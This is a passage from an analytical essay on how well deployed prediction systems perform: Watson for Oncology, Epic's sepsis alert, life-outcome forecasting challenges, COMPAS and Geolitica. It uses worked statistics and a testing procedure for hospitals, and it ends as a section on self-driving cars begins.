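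Differences in local practice explain much of the disagreement between Watson and doctors. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer with SOX, following Japanese practice, and Tian and colleagues calculate that adding this one combination to Watson would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. After South Korea's insurance system began to cover newer biological drugs, doctors used them for advanced colorectal cancer while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, and agreement fell from 64.2% to 20.3%. In several studies, agreement was also lower for older patients, whose other illnesses and frailty complicate the choice of treatment.

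In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, clinicians attributed 48% of their disagreements with Watson to clinical judgement and 11% to treatments being unavailable in China. They attributed another 33% to Watson departing from the main American guidelines, which is harder to explain as a local difference.

A low agreement score could still be useful to a buyer. Oncologists at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The hospital had good reason to ask for more evidence before paying, even though the oncologists had not shown that Watson was wrong in the other 67%.

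### The internal documents

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) described two presentations Norden gave inside IBM in the summer of 2017. According to the presentations, one or two doctors for each type of cancer had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, or hypothetical patients. There were 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were needed. Yet an IBM executive said in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

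Memorial Sloan Kettering confirmed that it had used synthetic cases and explained that old records can teach a program outdated care because treatments change so quickly. This is a reasonable argument for inventing training cases, but using them makes testing on real patients more important.

One slide described a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson had recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of a system test and did not involve a real patient, and there are no reports of harm to anyone in the documents.

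According to one of the presentations, IBM and its partners had designed the concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Informed customers would want proof that Watson improved quality, saved money or kept doctors closer to guidelines, but Norden thought the system as designed was unlikely to do any of these. He also advised against a rigorous study at that point, because it could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business.

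*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes IBM calling the report "not an accurate or timely representation". IBM said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of 84,000 patients. The slides were a year old by then, so IBM may have fixed some of the faults. But a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida had told IBM that his hospital bought Watson partly "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

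### What happened to Watson

IBM shelved Watson for Oncology around the end of 2020. In 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners bought Watson Health's data and analytics business and renamed it Merative. Fierce Healthcare's *Watson Health, under new investment firm ownership, is reborn as Merative* lists six product lines, and Watson for Oncology is not among them.

Products sold under the Watson name did better on smaller jobs. By 2021 IBM was selling Watson as a set of tools for tasks such as answering customers' routine questions. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson with services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks and found that it performed as well as they did, and sometimes better.

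Researchers now run agreement studies on large language models. Wu and colleagues found 15, several with only 10 or 20 patients. Agreement with tumour boards ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on 10 breast cancer cases to 93% in a study that used ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 171 prostate cancer cases. Those models are far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably agree with tumour boards more often.

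## The Epic sepsis alert and testing on another hospital's patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospital stays with sepsis a year and a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. But the early signs are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says it is hard to tell which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

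Epic Systems sells electronic records software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model ran inside that software, so it didn't lose access to patient records as MD Anderson's Watson project had. The first version was a formula with fixed weights. Every 15 or 20 minutes it combined data from a patient's record, such as test results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. When the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen, the software displayed an alert. Epic had developed the formula on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it properly.

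### The first large outside test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, none of whose data had been used to build it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The following table is based on their totals.

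| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays. A doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

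The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the alert threshold a hospital picks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But an alert set at 6 would miss one of the two sepsis cases, so a buyer needs the other measures too.

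Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63.

Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients whom the model caught. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, which Healthcare Innovation defines as antibiotics given before sepsis or within three hours after it. Those 183 were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* mistakenly describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but the model caught a larger share of that group. Still, the model flagged about 38 patients for each of the 183.

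### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Let p be the share of patients who have the condition, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then

$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

The top line is the share of all patients who have the condition and trigger an alert. The bottom line adds those who trigger an alert without having it. With Michigan's figures:

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12$$

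If the same model ran at a hospital where only 2% of patients had sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would fall to about 4%. Even a far better model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would reach only about 16%. Part of the false-alarm problem therefore comes from how rare sepsis is, so a better model would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

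### Billing codes and clinical criteria

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and even departments use differently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis but used a definition that was imprecise and of little clinical use.

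### Alerts that came after the doctor had acted

The 2021 study counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment earlier than that. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

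The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score can rise because of the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has slipped into the data used to predict it. The resulting alert may well be correct, but it comes when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues calculated the AUC on three sets of scores. Using all scores up to discharge, it was 0.87. Using only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62. Using only scores from before any sign that a doctor had begun testing or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In that third case, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about what picking patients at random would have achieved, since about 5% of all the stays involved sepsis.

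Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less, and this could explain the drop in Epic's model. To check, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so the harder task probably explains much of the drop in Epic's model. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if it had been relying on the doctors.

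Timing was a problem elsewhere too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Counting any alert during the stay, 31.4% of alerts went to patients with sepsis, but only 7.6% did if sepsis had to follow within six hours. The median warning time was zero minutes. The reported six-hour sensitivity was 14.7%, but that calculation omits 1,703 patients with sepsis. With them included, the model gave a warning within the six-hour window in 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%.

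### Differences between hospitals

A model can also perform differently at two hospitals that use the same definition of sepsis and count the same scores. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. When researchers later ran it at four health systems under a single definition, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's published range could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals that supplied its data but a poor guide to the model's performance at Michigan.

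### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alerts, and that every hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

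The point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts, but it can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold also means identifying fewer patients early. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 would have identified only 12.9% to 19.7% of patients in useful time before clinicians acted. When another study found that the alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had set the threshold too high and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both of Epic's replies are correct, but no threshold avoids the trade-off between fewer alerts and earlier ones.

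### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds together the results of many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 stays at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

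| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. It kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so it was no longer just flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The results largely supported Epic's own figure for version 2, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Anyone who judges version 2 by the 2021 study will underestimate it, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 using version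 2.

Most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could also miss many cases, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one (last row of the table). At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases.

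The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 counts as a suspected infection, so the alert can contribute to a patient being recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But all four systems had used the old alerts beforehand, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions shared.

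### A silent trial with three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, avoided this problem with a silent trial, which ran the model on live patients but hid the scores from their clinicians. Dutta and colleagues report results for 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

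At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model caught 82% of cases a median of 3.4 hours ahead. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct. No threshold brought the positive predictive value above 50%.

Easy cases also raised the overall AUC of 0.89 considerably. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where a hospital most needs to distinguish those with sepsis from those without, the AUC was 0.75.

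Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of that drop may reflect which patients remained in the comparison, since a separate measure of precision rose at the same time. An AUC of 0.75 is still far better than version 1's 0.47, but the drop is a reason for hospitals to repeat the check.

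### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most studies give each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or before discharge. But ward nurses have to deal with alerts as they arrive, and the same patient can trigger several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation by prediction in 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently without local training.

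Counting by patient, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked the model every hour, starting two hours after admission, and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The per-patient method favors the alert. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so they did not count false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had much less time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

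The figure of 0.62 probably understates the model's performance. Other studies of version 2 that scored each prediction found 0.75 to 0.86 over similar periods, using locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay, so the model's score could not benefit from the higher risk among new arrivals. But false alerts were also common outside Tufts. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

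Hospitals often mute alerts for hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, useful alerts for the same patients.

### Did patients do better?

None of these accuracy studies measured whether the alert saved lives. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital once an alert based on Epic's model was active. They doubt the result because the study relied on billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients, of whom 20 die, a death rate of 20%. The alert then leads doctors to record 50 additional patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls to 21 in 150, or 14%, even though the alert saved no one.

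AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, found no demonstrated effect of sepsis alert systems on adults' treatment, length of stay or mortality, though it rated the evidence as weak. Some alerts may still help, and randomised trials are the best way to find out.

### How a hospital can run its own test

The methods in these studies can be combined into a procedure for a hospital that is considering an alert of this kind.

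1. Decide who will receive the alert, what they should do about it and how many false alarms they can handle. Choose a definition of the condition and of its starting time before looking at any scores, and check the definition against a sample of patient records.
2. Match the model's inputs to the hospital's own records. If the model needs local training, use an earlier period for that and then leave the model alone. Mass General Brigham trained on January to May 2023 and tested on patients from 2024.
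3. Run the model silently and store every score with its time. If 3% of stays involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 6,700 stays to observe 200 cases. A hospital that already depends on an older alert can keep it on while the new model runs unseen.
4. Calculate the results using only scores from before the condition began, then again using only those from before the first relevant test or treatment order. Count patients who had no usable score in time as missed.
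5. At the planned threshold, and with any muting rule switched on, count the cases caught, the cases missed and the false alerts, both per patient and per alert. Do this separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care.
6. Compare the model with a simple rule based on vital signs, and count how many of the patients it caught were still waiting for treatment.
7. If the results justify going live, introduce the alert in some units before others, preferably in random order, and compare what happens to patients. Repeat the accuracy test from time to time, bearing in mind that doctors' responses to the alert will now affect the records used to judge it.

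## Predicting people's futures and the comparison with simple models

A sepsis alert predicts sepsis hours ahead, and doctors soon learn whether it was right. Governments and employers also buy software to predict, months or years ahead, who will commit another crime, do well in a job or neglect a child. Acting on such a prediction can make it hard to check. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score, the defendant has little chance to prove the score wrong.

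### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran a competition to find out how well anyone could make such forecasts with good data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, and visited the children's homes to test them and observe their surroundings. By the time the children were 9, the study had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

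Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade point average (GPA)
- the child's "grit", or perseverance and passion
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food or a doctor
- whether the household faced eviction
- whether the main caregiver lost a job through a layoff
- whether the main caregiver took part in job training

The organisers used the common task method, in which every contestant predicts the same outcomes from the same data and is scored by the same formula. Each team received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families to build a model with. The organisers held back the other half and split it into two parts. Teams could check their predictions against the first part on a public leaderboard, but nobody saw scores on the second part, the holdout data, until the competition ended. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

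This design protects researchers from fooling themselves. A researcher working alone can try dozens of models and report the one that looks best, without meaning to mislead anyone. A model can also overfit, meaning it learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for other people. Even a leaderboard can be misleading, because a team can keep adjusting its entry until the score rises. Scoring the final predictions on hidden data exposes all of these problems.

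The method also makes a poor result more credible. Salganik told his interviewers, Maffeo and Rudin, that if he had tried alone and failed, people might have blamed his skills or his choice of technique. It is harder to blame either when 160 teams fail.

### How much the complex models added

The organisers reported accuracy as R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

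Here y_i is the true outcome for family i, ŷ_i is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome among the training families. A perfect model scores 1, predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. Suppose three teenagers have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4, and the training average is 3. Predicting 3 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5 has squared errors totaling 0.5, so its R-squared is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

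The best entries had an R-squared of about 0.2 for material hardship and GPA, and Salganik and colleagues report 0.03 to 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An R-squared of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if the model had predicted the average for everyone.

The baseline was a standard regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries beat this baseline only slightly, and many did worse.

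The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. Their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. The teams also failed on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Another algorithm would therefore probably not have done much better with these data.

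A forecast with a low R-squared can still be useful, especially for rare events. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the training families had experienced eviction. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 families into 100 with a 24% risk of eviction and 900 with a 4% risk, and those risks are correct. Its R-squared is only about 0.06, but 24 of the 60 evictions will be in the first group. A charity that can help 100 families will therefore reach 40% of those facing eviction, compared with 10% if it picks at random. The other 76 families in that group will keep their homes anyway. That is acceptable if the charity is offering advice, but a landlord who used the model to reject tenants would mostly turn away reliable ones.

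### Has the ceiling moved since 2020?

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

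They also compared each selected model with a regression that used a single, automatically chosen variable. The median gain from the complex procedure was 0.01. Household income was fairly predictable, with an R-squared of 0.53, but the one-variable model also scored 0.53. On height, the complex procedure scored 0.62, against 0.33 for a model that used only the child's sex, but the simple model also reached 0.62 when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9.

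Cantrell and colleagues caution that many deployed systems predict only weeks or months ahead and learn from far more people, so they could be more accurate. But deployed systems must also predict for a later period, when the patterns they learned may no longer hold.

A Dutch competition called PreFer tested whether a much larger sample would help. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering the whole population, while others used a much smaller survey that asked people whether and when they wanted children.

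The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines positive predictive value (P) and sensitivity (S):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Best model: positive predictive value | 55% | 91% |
| Best model: sensitivity | 64% | 66% |
| Best model: F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
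| Simple demographic model: F1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions alone: F1 | not available | 0.64 |

The best models had F1 scores three times as high as a simple model using facts such as age, education and existing children, but this comparison makes the complex models look better than they were. The simple model predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above 50%, whereas several teams adjusted their thresholds to raise F1. Predicting a birth for everyone would have scored 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, both higher than the simple model's scores.

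Only 38% of the survey entries beat a model that used nothing but people's stated intentions, a much tougher baseline. The survey's advantage over the registers shrank when Sivak and colleagues adjusted for the different shares of people who had children in the two datasets. Even so, the best survey model, using data on about 1,000 people that included their plans, did at least as well as the best register model, which used decades of records on 4 million.

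Newer methods scored slightly below the winning model, which combined many decision trees and scored 0.59 on the registers. One team trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on sequences of life events. Another gave a language model further training on life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated people whose age, relationship and intentions were fully known, but left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Even in this simplified simulation, the best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. The real models scored well below that range, so biological chance explains only part of their error. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck,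 such as a break-up or a lost job.

Some outcomes become more predictable with new kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But an essay directly shows some of the writer's ability, and it can't contain much information about a future layoff.

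Overall, better information has raised accuracy more than complex models have. But the PreFer entries date from 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods, so current scores may not be a permanent limit.

### COMPAS, untrained people and two variables

American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that COMPAS uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998.

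*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions performed about as well as COMPAS. Police had rearrested 48% of the defendants, so someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

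The experiment made the task easier for people than it is in court. The descriptions contained only a few useful facts, and participants learned after every guess whether they were right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original result and then changed these conditions. When they asked about violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback 60%. But COMPAS was no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime, which was also right 89% of the time.

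A ranking test gave better evidence for the software. Lin and colleagues gave participants no feedback and fuller descriptions of people from a group in which 9% returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an older risk checklist called the LSI-R and 80% for a simple regression that the researchers fitted.

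Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested these results. Both studies recruited untrained people online, so neither shows how the software compares with experienced judges. But in both, a simple formula did about as well as COMPAS, which matters to a court thinking of buying it. Lin and colleagues' regression was right 68% of the time on the original cases, compared with 65% for COMPAS. They had fitted it to local data, which gave it an advantage, but a court could do the same.

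All these figures count arrests or returns to prison, which are an imperfect record of crime because police don't catch everyone and sometimes arrest the wrong person. COMPAS's errors also differed by race. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 ProPublica investigation in Florida, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

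### Geolitica in Plainfield

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold police departments software that used past crime reports to predict where a particular type of crime would occur during a particular shift. Each prediction covered a box of about 500 by 500 feet. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year.

Such forecasts are hard to check because Geolitica claimed that police patrols deter crime. If officers visit a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the crime. Plainfield avoided this problem by accident. Its police barely used the software, so the city in effect ran a silent trial. Police records show officers visiting only 129 of the 23,760 boxes.

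The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how the news outlet's reporters used these records. They excluded the 129 patrolled boxes and compared the rest with crimes reported between February and December 2018. They counted a forecast as correct if the police had a report of the predicted type of crime in that box during that shift. They enlarged each box to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

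The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. This rate makes the software look worse than it was, because it issued 80 forecasts a day while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days. If each crime could match only one forecast, even a perfect system issuing that many forecasts would have been right only 1.4% of the time.

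The share of crimes predicted is more informative. The software predicted 34 of the 336, or 10%. The Markup called its performance "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but did not calculate how well random predictions would have done. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 of the enlarged boxes. On average, about nine boxes for robbery and aggravated assault were active at a time, so boxes placed at random would have predicted about 2% of those crimes. Geolitica's predicted 20 of 139, or 14%. For burglary, random boxes would have predicted about 3%, and Geolitica's predicted 8 of 116, or 7%.

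The software therefore probably did much better than random guessing, at least for robbery and assault. But police officers don't choose their patrols at random, because they already know where crime tends to happen. Crime is often very concentrated. One study found that half of Seattle's reported crimes over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of its blocks. The right baseline would have been a map of the previous year's crimes, which The Markup did not test. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

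The Markup's check has other limits. Many victims never report crimes, so some forecasts that looked wrong may have been right. The check covered only one city, Plainfield, and Geolitica had warned Elgin that the software might not work well in places with little crime. It also can't show whether patrolling the boxes would have prevented any crimes.

By the time The Markup published its findings, Geolitica was preparing to close at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

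### Are small gains worth having?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems like COMPAS fail for shared reasons that better technology can't easily fix. It uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Such systems are inaccurate, and they often predict a convenient substitute, such as arrest, instead of the outcome officials care about. They can fail when the population changes, treat some groups worse than others and encourage people to game them. People also struggle to challenge the decisions.

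Even an accurate prediction may not be enough for an official to decide what to do. A model might correctly identify defendants who will miss a court date without showing whether jail, a text message or a bus ticket would solve the problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that each of these systems should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws.

Defenders reply that officials have to make these decisions anyway, and that human judgement has many of the same flaws. Suppose 90 of 1,000 released prisoners will return to prison unless they are supervised, and the state can supervise 500. At the rates in Lin and colleagues' ranking test, untrained people would select 52 of those 90, the LSI-R 67 and the simple regression 72. The improvement is modest but worth having if supervision works.

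But even the regression would select 428 people for supervision who would not have returned to prison. This mistake costs some money if supervision means help with finding work, but if it means detention, the state is locking them up for crimes they would not have committed. Small gains in accuracy are therefore a much better reason to offer help than to punish. They are also a weak reason to buy expensive products, since the simple regression did best.

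Calling all such forecasts impossible tasks, in Raji and colleagues' sense, is too strong, because the data have some connection to the outcomes. Whether a forecast is useful depends on what an agency does with it. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) turns from prediction to intervention. Salganik and all four critics of predictive optimization contributed to the paper. An agency that takes this approach has to measure what happens to people after it starts using a system, as well as how often the forecasts are right.

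An agency can at least find out first whether it needs the product. Salganik suggested to Maffeo and Rudin that governments could buy only systems that had gone through a common task evaluation. An agency could give several vendors the same old records, hide the outcomes of more recent cases and score everyone's predictions once. It should also enter predictions from its own caseworkers and from a formula with two to four variables. If the formula predicts as well as the best product, the agency can use it for almost nothing and publish it so that people can check their own scores.

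## Self-driving cars and the evidence from miles driven

Between 2015 and 2020, carmakers and technology companies repeatedly announced dates by which cars would drive themselves. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about people's lives, because it is clear whether a driverless taxi service exists by the promised date.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | In 2018 Tesla drivers still had to supervise their cars constantly |
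| Lyft's president, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | In 2021 people still drove nearly all of them |
| Ford, 2016: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing the system, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
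| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis in the first two years of production | Nearly 4,000 robotaxis in a June 2026 recall |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Even Waymo, the most successful of these companies, fell far short of its forecast. Musk made similar predictions almost every year. In July 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year. In November 2026 the robotaxis served eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area with drivers supervising, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

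### The Uber and Cruise crashes

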